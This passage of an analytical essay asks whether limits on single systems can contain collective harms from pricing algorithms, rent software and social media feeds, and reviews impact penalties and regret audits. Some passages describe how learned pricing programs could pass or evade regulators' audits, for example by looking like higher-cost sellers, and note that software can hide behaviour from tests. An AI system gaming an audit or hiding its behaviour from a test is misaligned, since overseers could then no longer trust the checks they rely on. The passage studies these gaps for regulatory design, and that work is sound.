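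This is fair about the burden of proof. The experiments show that s could be large without being detected, but that is not evidence that it is large. The null results also make a large s somewhat less likely, because most of the routes through other people still end with someone being swayed by a post they read. If cutting posts from like-minded sources by a third doesn't change opinions, gradually increasing them might also do little.

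Still, the results on X weaken that second argument, since some posts did sway readers within weeks. The reply also assumes that no study could answer a question that these experiments can't. Pricing researchers got round the same difficulty by comparing whole local markets, and social media researchers could similarly compare whole communities with and without the technology.

### Comparing whole campuses

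Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread from college to college over the next two years or so. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the dates of its arrival to a long-running national survey of students' health. Because Facebook reached a whole campus at once, their estimate of its impact includes effects that reached students through friends and classmates, even students who never joined.

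Braghieri and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access to Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms, and that more students said poor mental health was harming their academic work.

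The method depends on the assumption that the two groups of colleges would have followed the same trend without Facebook. Selective universities got access first, so if stress was already rising faster at Harvard than at a community college, the estimated effect of Facebook would include that difference.

*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out a more basic problem for the argument about feeds. Facebook in those years had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content to rank. The US Surgeon General's advisory on social media and young people's mental health cites the study, but the study can't show what engagement ranking does. It does show that an effect on a whole community can be measured, which answers the objection that such claims are untestable.

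None of these studies tested ranking itself in this way. When a company changes its ranking, the change usually reaches everybody, which leaves no unaffected community for comparison. For a proper test, a platform would have to turn ranking off in randomly chosen cities or countries for a year or more, and researchers would have to track what authors post there as well as what readers think. Cities would work poorly for a platform where most posts come from elsewhere, since local authors would still be writing for a national audience. Countries with their own languages would isolate the effect better, but there are few of them, so only a large effect would stand out from ordinary political differences between countries.

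## Whether each system was harmless on its own

Experiments that change one feed at a time can find no effect even if a whole population has drifted. The argument's second premise treats this as typical, holding that each system was harmless on its own and that harm appeared only when many ran together. Some writers make the same claim about AI agents. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that agents that would never spread misinformation individually can still produce a cascade of false beliefs as a group, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) states the general point as "Alignment does not compose".

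"Harmless on its own" can mean at least four things:

- removing this one system would change nothing
- its operator meant no harm
- it behaves as a fair competitor would
- its measured impact lies under some threshold

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, so each petrol station's pricing algorithm may have been harmless on its own in one sense but not in another.

### Removing one system

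*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more of them overfish, all the fish die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. Under the paper's initial definition, blame depends on how much an action raised the chance of the bad outcome and how much the person would have given up by acting differently. No fisherman's choice made much difference, so each gets almost no blame, although the group killed the fish.

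The road with two petrol stations is different because, as Clark and Ershov reported, margins in small German markets rose only when every station had adopted pricing software. Removing the software from either station should therefore bring margins back down, if the process also works in reverse, which their data don't show. Removing one station's software would have no measurable effect across Germany as a whole. But in the small markets, where the increases were largest, each station's software seems to have been necessary for the harm, so it was not harmless in this sense.

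For feeds, the answer depends on whether "one system" means one user's feed or a company's whole platform. The experiments on Facebook and X suggest that changing one user's feed has little effect on that user's opinions, and it presumably has even less on anyone else's. The effect of removing a whole platform is a separate question, and two groups of economists have tried to measure how much people would value its removal.

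### Leaving TikTok alone or together

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The students named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They knew that the researchers might later draw an offer at random and make it only to students who had named that amount or less, so students who exaggerated could miss an offer they would have accepted.

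The students then considered a larger plan, which would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at their university. They said how much they would need to be paid to leave if the other participants had also been asked to leave. They then said whether they would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participants to leave together.

| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
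|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave after others had been asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The average TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to give up the app alone, but would pay $24 to have it gone from campus. Bursztyn and colleagues treat the $79 difference between receiving $55 and paying $24 as the cost of being left out while everyone else stays. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53. When they asked users who wanted the platform gone why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

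*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, includes students who didn't use the apps. Including them raises the average payment for everyone to leave to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Only 5% of participants would have preferred a world without map apps, which makes it less likely that the students were just expressing a dislike of phones.

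The participants may not be typical of students, since only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. They also gave the larger plan only about a 45% chance of going ahead, although those who thought it likelier were keener to see the apps go. The most important limit for the argument about feeds is that the students were valuing a whole platform, including their friends, their messages and the ranking. The results show that an app can be worth having for each user and still leave the average user worse off, but they don't show how much of that is due to engagement ranking.

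If one platform disappeared, its rivals would probably take over much of its role. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 young American TikTok users in January 2025, days before a possible national ban. They asked how much each user would need to be paid to give up another app if TikTok stayed, if that user alone left TikTok, and if the ban went ahead. When the user left alone, the share who valued Instagram more without TikTok exceeded the share who valued it less by 14 percentage points. Under the ban, this gap was 48 points. For Snapchat, the gaps were about zero and 15 points, respectively.

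The researchers also followed more than 800 students at the University of Chicago who agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes less on those apps, students spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. In some earlier experiments that removed an app from one person at a time, the increase was between 0.9 and 4.1 minutes. The Chicago exercise had no randomised control group, and some of the other apps, such as Snapchat, are mainly for messaging. Still, if the pattern holds, each company could truthfully claim that removing its feed alone would barely reduce the time people spend on feeds.

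### Intentions and fair competition

A petrol station owner who buys pricing software wants more profit. Harrington notes that such software can pay for itself even if no rival adopts it, because it responds better to changes in demand. Buying it therefore does not show that an owner wants to weaken competition. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the petrol brands or software companies in their study.

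The suppliers are harder to clear, because they can sell more software if their clients' profits rise. Harrington quotes a 2018 warning from Germany's Monopolies Commission, a government advisory body. The commission warned that a supplier might knowingly sell software that could contribute to collusion, and might even see this as an advantage. It did not claim to have found such a supplier. Harrington also discloses that a defendant in a lawsuit over hotels' use of a data company retained him after he had begun the study.

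Social media companies may have wanted only engagement, with any effect on politics or mood as a by-product. But Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out that a company also has an incentive to make things worse for people who don't use its product, since this can raise demand. For example, people without accounts can't see the comments on TikTok videos or full threads on X. These restrictions don't prove that motive, since companies have other reasons to want people to sign in.

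Good intentions are weak evidence that a system is harmless. An inspector can't detect them in a pricing algorithm's code, and drivers pay the same price whatever the station owner intended.

A more useful test is whether a system behaves like a fair competitor, and the petrol stations do better on it than on the other tests. Most people would call it fair to match a rival's price cut, and according to Clark and Ershov, a company that adopts pricing software without coordinating with rivals breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions. However, in Brown and MacKay's linear demand example, a fast seller that always matches its rival raises both sellers' prices to the level a single owner would choose.

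*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) takes this further, for a no-regret learner whose rival sets prices at random and never reacts to it. Suppose the learner also meets a stricter standard, under which it could not have earned more by replacing any one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. Then, for some distribution of the rival's prices, neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm, even though prices stay above the competitive level. Regret audits, which check sellers against standards of this kind, would therefore find little wrong with either seller.

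Rent software does worse on this test. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents fitted a model in which users of the same product maximised their joint profit, whereas a fair competitor would maximise only its own. An individual landlord may see only a recommended rent and believe it is competing normally. For feeds, showing people what they are likely to click on is ordinary competition for attention, but making life worse for people who stay off the platform is much harder to defend that way.

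### Impacts under a threshold

AI safety researchers have turned the idea of a small enough impact into a formula. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of an impact penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × distance between the actual state and a baseline state

The weight β sets how much the penalty matters. A robot gains little by breaking a vase to cross a room faster, so a suitable β makes going around the vase the better choice. The same β lets the robot break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a formula of the same form, and its baseline is a world in which the AI was never turned on.

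The choice of baseline explains why such a penalty can miss collective effects. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the state of the room at the start, the robot has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because it would be penalized for the change if the customer ate it. One remedy is to use as the baseline what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot is not penalized for it. But this baseline also includes everything that other systems do.

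Suppose 1,000 systems each raise a price index by 0.01%, and a regulator allows each system to move it by at most 0.05%. The test for each system compares the index with what it would be if that system alone were off. The difference is 0.01%, so every system passes. Together they raise the index from 100 to 110, or to about 110.5 if the increases compound. If each system raised the index by the full 0.05%, the total increase would be 50% before compounding.

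The regulator could cap the total at 1% by lowering the limit to 0.001% each. But that limit is right only for 1,000 systems, and an inspector examining one system can't tell how many others there are. Measuring every change from the starting state would count the whole 10%, but it would also attribute changes in the oil price to each system.

A penalty with no threshold works better in this example. If each increase of 0.01% costs the public €100 and the penalty for it is also €100, a system that gains €60 from the increase will stop and one that gains €150 will continue. The small charges add up as the small harms do. A carbon tax works the same way. But someone still has to detect an effect of 0.01% in an index that may move by more than that every day. One of the definitions that Armstrong and Levinstein propose deliberately excludes such effects, since an AI counts as low impact if its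 influence is lost in the noise of the world.

### When the harm needs both stations

In the second example, the harm appears only when both systems are running. Take the road where the two stations sell 10,000 litres a day, and suppose that the margin rises from 7 cents to 10 only if both adopt the software. Station A adopts first and nothing happens. Station B adopts a month later and drivers start to pay €300 a day more. There are at least three ways to divide that harm between them:

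| Method | Station A | Station B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each for the change when it adopted | €0 | €300 | €300 |
| Charge each for what would disappear if it now switched off | €300 | €300 | €600 |
| Shapley split | €150 | €150 | €300 |

The Shapley value, a standard idea in game theory, is the average of what a member adds to a group across every order in which the members could have joined. Station A adds nothing if it comes first and €300 if it comes second, so its average is €150. Friedenberg and Halpern use this value to divide a group's blame among its members, and show that it is the only division with certain desirable properties. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists several later schemes that use it in a similar way.

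The equal split seems fairer, since the stations did the same thing and only the date differed. It would also remove the motive, because each station earns exactly €150 a day more at the higher margin. But the calculation needs the outcome for every possible combination of adopters, which means four combinations for two stations and more than a million for 20. Someone also has to measure the harm to the whole market before it can be split, so the Shapley value can't help an inspector discover harm by looking at a single station.

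Charging the last adopter for everything would work here, though it looks unfair. Station B would face a €300 penalty for a €150 gain, so it would not adopt, and drivers would keep the lower price. This makes the second example less damaging to limits on single systems than the first, provided that the test happens on the real road. But if both stations consider the software in the same week, each compares itself with a rival that doesn't have it, so both score zero and adopt. That is a realistic worry, because most adoption in Germany came within one summer.

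Armstrong and Levinstein describe a version of the second example in which the joint effect is useful. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, must aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other, and each has goals that concern only worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI counts as low impact, but together they deflect the asteroid.

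They also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their separate decisions. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, which they call a patch. This probably would not help with the petrol stations, because the same indifference lets Alice and Bob have a large joint effect while each scores as low impact.

### One system or many

All four tests assume that it is clear what counts as one system. The cases have at least three different structures:

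| Structure | Source of the drift | What an inspector would need to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent systems | Separate programs responding to one another | Several programs running together in their market |
| Many customers of a shared supplier | One product that serves competitors | The product, its data and its list of clients |
| One very large system with many users | One program acting on a whole population | The program and the population it reaches |

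German petrol belongs in one of the first two rows, but the evidence doesn't show which. Stations adopted a2i Systems' software so widely that some neighbours probably used the same product. That alone wouldn't make it a case of a shared supplier. If each copy learns only from its own station's sales and the prices everyone can see, two copies of one product are much like two separate programs. Clark and Ershov are concerned about a product that collects data from all its clients and shares it among them. Such a product would act as the hub of a cartel, and an inspector could find the problem in the product itself.

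Rent software is the clearest case of a shared supplier. Many landlords used it, but Calder-Wang and Kim found clear signs of coordination only among users of the same product. The plaintiffs suing RealPage also blame the shared software, so this case is weak evidence that separate systems that look harmless add up to harm.

Feeds fit the third row best. TikTok had more than 170 million users in the United States in early 2025, and one company could change the ranking for all of them. Counted as one system, the whole feed may have a very large impact on its own. The company could measure that impact with a country-wide test, which no station owner could run. Treating each user's feed as a separate narrow agent would give 170 million harmless systems, but only by dividing one system into pieces.

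If the operators knew that their feeds were harming people, feeds are a poor precedent for harm that nobody chose. They would be more like a factory that knowingly polluted a river, for which the usual remedies are disclosure, liability and inspection of that one factory. The experiments on feeds don't establish what the companies knew. Meta would mostly have learned from its own 2020 experiments with academics that the effects on political attitudes were too small to detect, though the experiments measured only one user's feed at a time.

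Not knowing wouldn't entirely excuse the companies either. Friedenberg and Halpern allow blame to depend on what someone ought to have believed, as with a drunk driver who thinks it is safe to drive. They also assign more blame to a group that could easily have coordinated. By that standard, a few platform companies would carry more blame than thousands of station owners, although competition law may restrict what rivals can agree on.

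Feeds can still serve as a precedent for a narrower claim, that rules for one company could fail for the same reason as rules for one petrol station. The platforms compete for the same users, and the Chicago students' behaviour suggests that a company that makes its feed less absorbing may lose their time to the others. But there are only a few of these systems, all very large and visible, and a regulator could examine every one. Of the cases with measured effects, only petrol could still be an example of many small, separate systems causing harm together, and only if the neighbouring stations were running software that was separate in practice.

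## Limits placed on single systems, and what they achieved

The argument's third premise is that limits on single systems did not contain the drift in prices or attention. An obvious reply is that hardly anyone has tried such limits. The petrol stations and landlords in the main studies bought software to earn more, and neither study describes any limit meant to protect customers in that software.

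Researchers have designed limits for single pricing systems, but the tests described here all use simulated sellers. In contrast, several social media companies have changed how their own feeds rank posts or tried to curb the time users spend on them. Some figures are public, though most come from the companies themselves and describe what people saw or how long they stayed.

### An audit of one seller's prices

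An inspector could read a pricing program's code or run the program on invented data, but neither method is reliable. Reading the code of the Q-learning programs that punished price cuts would not have shown this behaviour, because the programs learned it. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that software can hide bad behaviour from a test. They propose auditing the records that pricing software produces while it sells to real customers.

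The audit requires a seller's prices to be close to the most profitable ones, given what its rivals were charging at the time. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, and an inspector can check it from that seller's records alone, so the audit constrains each system individually.

The auditor measures calibrated regret, which is stricter than ordinary regret against the best single price. For each price the seller used, the auditor works out how much more another price would have earned on those occasions, then adds up the gains. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller can recognise customers who don't value either product highly, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller's ordinary regret is zero. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 each time it charged 0.66, and calibrated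 regret includes that gain.

On the road with two petrol stations, suppose the rival keeps its margin at 10 cents, and each morning station A's software sets its own margin at 10 cents with a probability of 90% or 7 cents with a probability of 10%. For each day, station A hands over those probabilities, the price it charged and the litres it sold, but not its code.

The auditor first estimates how much A would have sold at each price. On days when A chose 7 cents, it sold 9,000 litres. The auditor divides this by the 10% probability of A choosing that price to get 90,000, and counts every other day as zero. If A chose 7 cents on ten days out of 100, the average over all 100 days is 9,000 litres. This method keeps the estimate right on average when the software changes its probabilities, for example by cutting prices more often at weekends.

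The auditor then calculates A's calibrated regret. On the 90 days when A charged 10 cents, it earned €500 a day, and 7 cents would have earned €630. On the other ten days, A already had the better price. Averaged over all 100 days, the €130 difference gives a calibrated regret of €117 a day.

That figure assumes that the auditor knows A's costs. If A also pays something else on each litre, such as card fees, low prices look less attractive and the regret shrinks:

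| Extra cost per litre | Daily profit at 10 cents | Daily profit at 7 cents | Regret per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €500 | €630 | €117 |
| 1 cent | €450 | €540 | €81 |
| 2 cents | €400 | €450 | €45 |
| 3.25 cents | €337.50 | €337.50 | €0 |

The auditor estimates the seller's regret using whichever plausible cost gives the lowest figure, adds a margin for sampling error, and passes the seller if the total is at most twice the regret that the regulator tolerates. With enough data, a seller whose real regret is within the tolerance will pass with high probability, such as 95%. A seller whose regret is at least twice the tolerance at every plausible cost will fail with the same probability.

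If all sellers' regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could earn more by replacing any of its prices with another, given how its rivals price. On this road that means 7 cents, which earns more whatever the rival does. Auditing one station might be enough, since its rival would then have a reason to lower its price too. But both owners would earn less than at the higher price, so neither would volunteer for an audit. A law that made every station pass one would regulate the whole market, like the limit of one price increase a day.

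### How much data the audit needs

Hartline and colleagues give a number of rounds that is always enough for the guarantee to hold:

rounds = 2 × ln(2k² ÷ α) × (k × p ÷ r)² × (1 ÷ π + 1)²

Here k is the number of prices the seller chooses from, α is the accepted error rate, p is the highest price, r is the tolerated regret and π is the smallest probability with which the software charges any price. With ten prices, an error rate of 5%, a tolerance of 1% of the highest price and π of 1%, the formula gives about 170 billion rounds. A petrol station that changed its price every five minutes would take 1.6 million years to complete that many. This is a worst-case figure, and a useful audit might need far less data, but the method suits busy online marketplaces better than petrol stations.

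The 2024 version also requires the software to charge every possible price occasionally. With ten possible prices and a 1% minimum for each, one way to comply is to set the price at random in 10% of rounds, which costs the seller money and could confuse customers.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement. When a seller has never charged some price, the auditor assumes the highest sales consistent with the records. Those are the sales at the next lower price it did charge, because raising a price shouldn't win customers. If station A had never charged less than 10 cents, the auditor would assume that 7 cents would have won all 10,000 litres and put its regret at €200 a day. The seller therefore has to collect the evidence needed to pass the audit.

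### What the audit would catch and what it would miss

The auditor judges results, so the reason for a high price matters little. In Brown and MacKay's linear demand example, a fast seller that always matches its rival's price ends up charging 2.00, though it would earn a third more at 1.33. That seller would fail the audit. So would a seller that charges 2.00 because it has misjudged demand, and so would the clients of a shared supplier that recommends 2.00 to everyone.

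The audit can also catch a seller that exploits a rival's learning algorithm. In the kind of pair that *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* describes, an audit would find little wrong with the learner, but Hartline and colleagues point out that the manipulating seller would fail. In the example of the coin-flipping seller, B earns 24 cents a day on average and would have earned 98 by always charging 98 cents, so its regret is 74 cents a day. The regulator has to audit both sellers to find the manipulator.

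The audit's biggest gap is uncertainty about sellers' costs. In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Over a million rounds, the sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 they would charge in their most profitable equilibrium. At its true cost, the first seller had a regret of about 0.012 a round, twice the example threshold of 0.006. If the auditor accepted that its cost might be 0.30, its regret fell to about 0.003 and it passed. It passed without lying about its costs, because its prices looked like those of a competitive seller with a cost three times as high.

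The threshold is hard to set because one that seems strict in terms of profit can allow a large rise in price. In the same simulation, the first seller's price was 20% above the equilibrium, but its regret was only about 7% of its profit, because small changes around the best price barely affect profit.

Hartline and colleagues suggest narrowing the range of possible costs by investigating the market or requiring third-party software to log the cost each client enters. Wholesale petrol prices are easy to find, but landlords' costs are much harder to observe, and Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer them.

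Sellers can also pass the test while ignoring information that would have led them to lower prices, since nobody can see what a seller chose not to use. The test applies to one run of the software, so a program that randomly chooses whether to collude or compete passes if it competes on that run, even if the auditor knows the choice is random.

The audit may also miss high prices that result from one seller changing its prices faster than another. Suppose the fast seller always responds with its most profitable price, and so has no regret. If the auditor treats a week as one round for the slow seller, that seller's sales at each price already reflect the fast seller's reaction, so its high price looks like its best one. Both sellers could pass with prices 5% and 14% above the competitive level. This is an inference from Brown and MacKay's example, since the audit's model has all sellers setting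 prices in the same rounds.

Some innocent sellers would fail such a test. In his review *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) notes that a seller who commits to a high price to lead rivals to raise theirs can't be told apart from one who has no idea what to charge. He regards both as uncompetitive. That seems reasonable for companies that buy software to maximise profit, because good algorithms are easy to obtain, but it would be harsh on a shop owner who sets prices by habit.

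### Limits on what the software can see

A regulator could instead limit the information a program uses to set prices, for example by showing it only a rival's average price. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, this limit made learned punishment rare when the programs seldom changed prices at the same time. The researchers also suggest randomly varying the timing of price changes, particularly where software can't easily read a rival's current price.

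An inspector could check either limit on a single program. But a station that adopted the average-price limit when its rival had not would respond late to the rival's price cuts and lose drivers, so before adopting it, a station would need assurance that its rival had the same limit. Petrol prices are also displayed on the forecourt, so it would be difficult to hide them from software without hiding them from drivers.

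*Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) studies Q-learning sellers in a market where demand rises and falls unpredictably. It concludes that restricting information sharing may strengthen collusion, which can raise prices.

The petrol example suggests one possible reason. Undercutting from 10 cents gains a station €130 on an ordinary day and €260 on a day with twice the traffic, but the rival's response still costs it €150 a day once traffic returns to normal. A station that can recognise busy days therefore has a stronger incentive to cut its price on them. Software that can't recognise them might keep the price high.

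Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, object to broader bans, which would stop algorithms from exchanging any information, even through their prices. They show that programs with low calibrated regret sometimes can't avoid producing valuable information, meaning information that lets a program earn more than any single fixed action would. Their proof uses a game with these payoffs:

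| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 rounds | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Last 50 rounds | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A program that always took the same action would earn at most 0. A program with no calibrated regret has to take action 1 throughout the first half, because the game might never change, and so earns 25. In the second half it can take action 1 at most 25 more times, because after that its losses would outweigh the 25 points and it would have done better to take action 3 each time it took action 1. It takes action 2 for the remaining 25 rounds or more and ends with at least 25 points. Its actions now carry information about the conditions it faces. Hartline and colleagues then prove that a second learning program can produce the same effect in place of a scripted change.

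A regulator therefore can't always require sellers to pass the regret audit and also forbid their programs from creating valuable information. But the proof relies on specially built games and on programs that change their behaviour gradually, and Hartline and colleagues accept that such worst cases may not be typical. The proof isn't evidence against narrower limits, such as the restrictions on rivals' data in the US settlement with RealPage. Hartline and colleagues also recommend closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of software that pools competitors' sensitive data.

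### A penalty for changing users' tastes

For feeds, the nearest equivalent of an impact penalty is one that Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated users. A platform can't observe tastes directly, so it has to infer them from the posts it showed and the ones people chose. Carroll and colleagues assumed that a known rule links tastes to choices, and that under it people usually pick posts that match their tastes. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each to estimate a user's tastes at the next step. The model can predict how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.

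The penalty also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues used two "safe shifts", changes in taste that they were willing to trust. In the cruder one, tastes don't change at all, and in the other, they change as they would if the user saw randomly chosen posts, which stands in for having no recommender. The recommender's objective adds up how well its posts suit the user's current tastes, their original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under the random feed.

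Suppose a feed has made a user fond of angry posts. Ten angry posts might score 9 by the user's current tastes, 1 by their original tastes and 2 by the random-feed tastes, for a total of 12. Ten calm posts might score 6 on each measure, for a total of 18, so the penalised recommender would show the calm posts.

| Score | Next-click recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon with penalty |
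|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked in the simulation, but it reduced engagement by 30% compared with the long-horizon recommender and 8% compared with the next-click one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that already optimises for long-run use is unlikely to see a 30% loss that way.

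These results come from a recommender trained on the simulated users. When trained on the learned model of those users instead, it did nearly as well, scoring 5.61 by original tastes. The learned model was less useful for measuring harm. It estimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's score by original tastes at 1.28, when the true score was −0.08. It still ranked the recommenders in the right order, so it could help a company choose between two feeds, but an inspector who relied on its scores would have thought the worst feed mildly good for users.

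The random feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because in the simulation it moved users' tastes in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. On a real platform, a random feed would also include any drift in what people post, so the penalty wouldn't cover that drift. A penalty on one company's feed also doesn't affect the feed of a rival that keeps the 30%.

### Changes that platforms made to their own feeds

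In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would prioritize posts likely to start "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. He told investors that month that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. The company's revenue still grew by 37% that year.

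Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, report that Facebook's researchers later found that the new formula rewarded posts that people argued about. It gave a like 1 point and a substantial comment 30. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they published. One Polish party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%.

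The evidence consists of leaked memos and estimates by parties with a reason to blame the software, and nobody compared the results with a Facebook that had kept its old formula. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. The case is still awkward for limits on single systems, because the company accepted some loss of use for the sake of its users' welfare, but it replaced one measure of engagement with another, and people who post adapted to the new one.

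In January 2019, YouTube began recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. YouTube reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020), an outside study, found that recommendations of conspiracy videos had become about 40% less common. This figure and YouTube's own measure different things, but both suggest a large reduction. Of the changes described here, this is the clearest success for a limit on one company's system. The limit probably cost YouTube little, because the company estimated that borderline videos made up less than 1% of what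 people watched. Neither figure shows whether people believed fewer conspiracy theories, or whether they found the videos by searching or on other sites.

In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could continue by entering a passcode. Court papers from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, which NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on in October 2024, cite an internal test in which teenagers' average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok said that the lawsuit quoted its documents selectively. If the figures are right, they are weak evidence of whether time limits work, because users could dismiss this one in seconds.

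Facebook also tried ranking by something other than engagement. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the company trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and pushed those posts down the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a weaker version that left the number of visits unchanged.

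This is the most direct evidence of why a company might abandon a limit that works. It fits the simulation by Milli and colleagues, in which ranking by what users said they wanted made the feed less angry, but it also shows the drop in use, which a simulation based on a survey can't measure. That drop may depend on how long the test runs. Meta's data scientists reported in 2022 that sending people fewer notifications reduced their use of Facebook at first, but that after a year use had risen above its original level. A company that judges each change by a few weeks of data would miss such a gain.

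These figures don't show whether competitors benefited. TikTok grew quickly in the years after Facebook's 2018 change, but it was also growing among people who had never used Facebook much. The behaviour of the University of Chicago students suggests that a limit strong enough to cut use would help competitors, but TikTok's prompt was too weak to test this.

### Changing the feed on a simulated platform

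In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested several changes to a simulated platform whose users were language models with profiles based on American survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another, and no software ranked posts by predicted engagement for each user. Even so, users mostly followed others from their own party, a few accounts received most of the attention, and more partisan accounts received more than moderate ones.

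Larooij and Törnberg then tested six remedies, and the improvements were modest at best. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme accounts more prominent. Favouring posts that appeal across party lines weakened the link between partisanship and attention but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

If real platforms work like this, limits on ranking will achieve little, because the drift comes from what people choose to repost and whom they then follow. That would support the third premise and weaken the first, since the ranking software would not be the main cause of the drift. It would also fit the experiment on X, where the ranked feed had a lasting effect through the accounts users had started to follow. But the simulated users are language models trained on large amounts of online text, and they may reproduce familiar online quarrels whatever the platform's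 design.

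## Market-wide rules on fuel prices and rent software

Governments have tried rules that bind every seller in a market, most visibly for petrol. Austria has let stations raise their prices only once a day since 2011, and Germany adopted a similar rule in April 2026. Both rules limit when stations can raise prices but leave the pricing software in place, so they test the argument's fourth premise only loosely. If margins fell, the rule would have contained a price rise whatever its cause, but even if they rose, a rule aimed at the software could still work.

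In the United States, lawsuits and new laws have dealt with rent software more directly, mainly by limiting how suppliers may use rival landlords' data.

### Publishing every price

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report their price changes almost in real time to a unit of the federal competition authority, and drivers can see the prices in apps. A driver who sees that a station two streets away is 4 cents cheaper can go there, which should push prices down.

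The same feed shows every station what its rivals charge. In simulations by Conjeaud and colleagues, pricing programs kept punishing price cuts when they could read a rival's current price. A rule meant to help drivers may therefore have helped the software keep prices high, though this is a guess based on simulations.

Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* that German stations went from one price cycle a day to seven or eight, and that by early 2026 they were changing prices more than 20 times a day. In these cycles, which economists call Edgeworth cycles, stations undercut each other in small steps until one raises its price sharply and the others follow. Pricing software spread over the same years, so the extra cycles could come from the software, the feed or both.

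### One increase a day in Austria

Under the Austrian rule, a petrol station can cut its price at any time but raise it only once a day. This could help drivers, who learn when petrol is cheap and can wait for it. It could also help the stations. In an ordinary price cycle, the first station to raise its price loses customers until its rivals follow, but if all stations raise prices at the same hour, none has to go first. A station that cuts its price in the afternoon also can't undo the cut until the next day, which probably makes owners more reluctant to start a price war.

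The evaluations disagree, and later papers summarise the same evaluation differently. Denter (2026), in *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, reports that Becker and colleagues found lower prices after the Austrian rule, especially for petrol. Jung and colleagues cite the same 2021 paper as evidence of no clear effect on average prices. Becker and colleagues used a stronger method than anyone has yet applied to Germany, a synthetic control, which compares Austria with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match its earlier prices.

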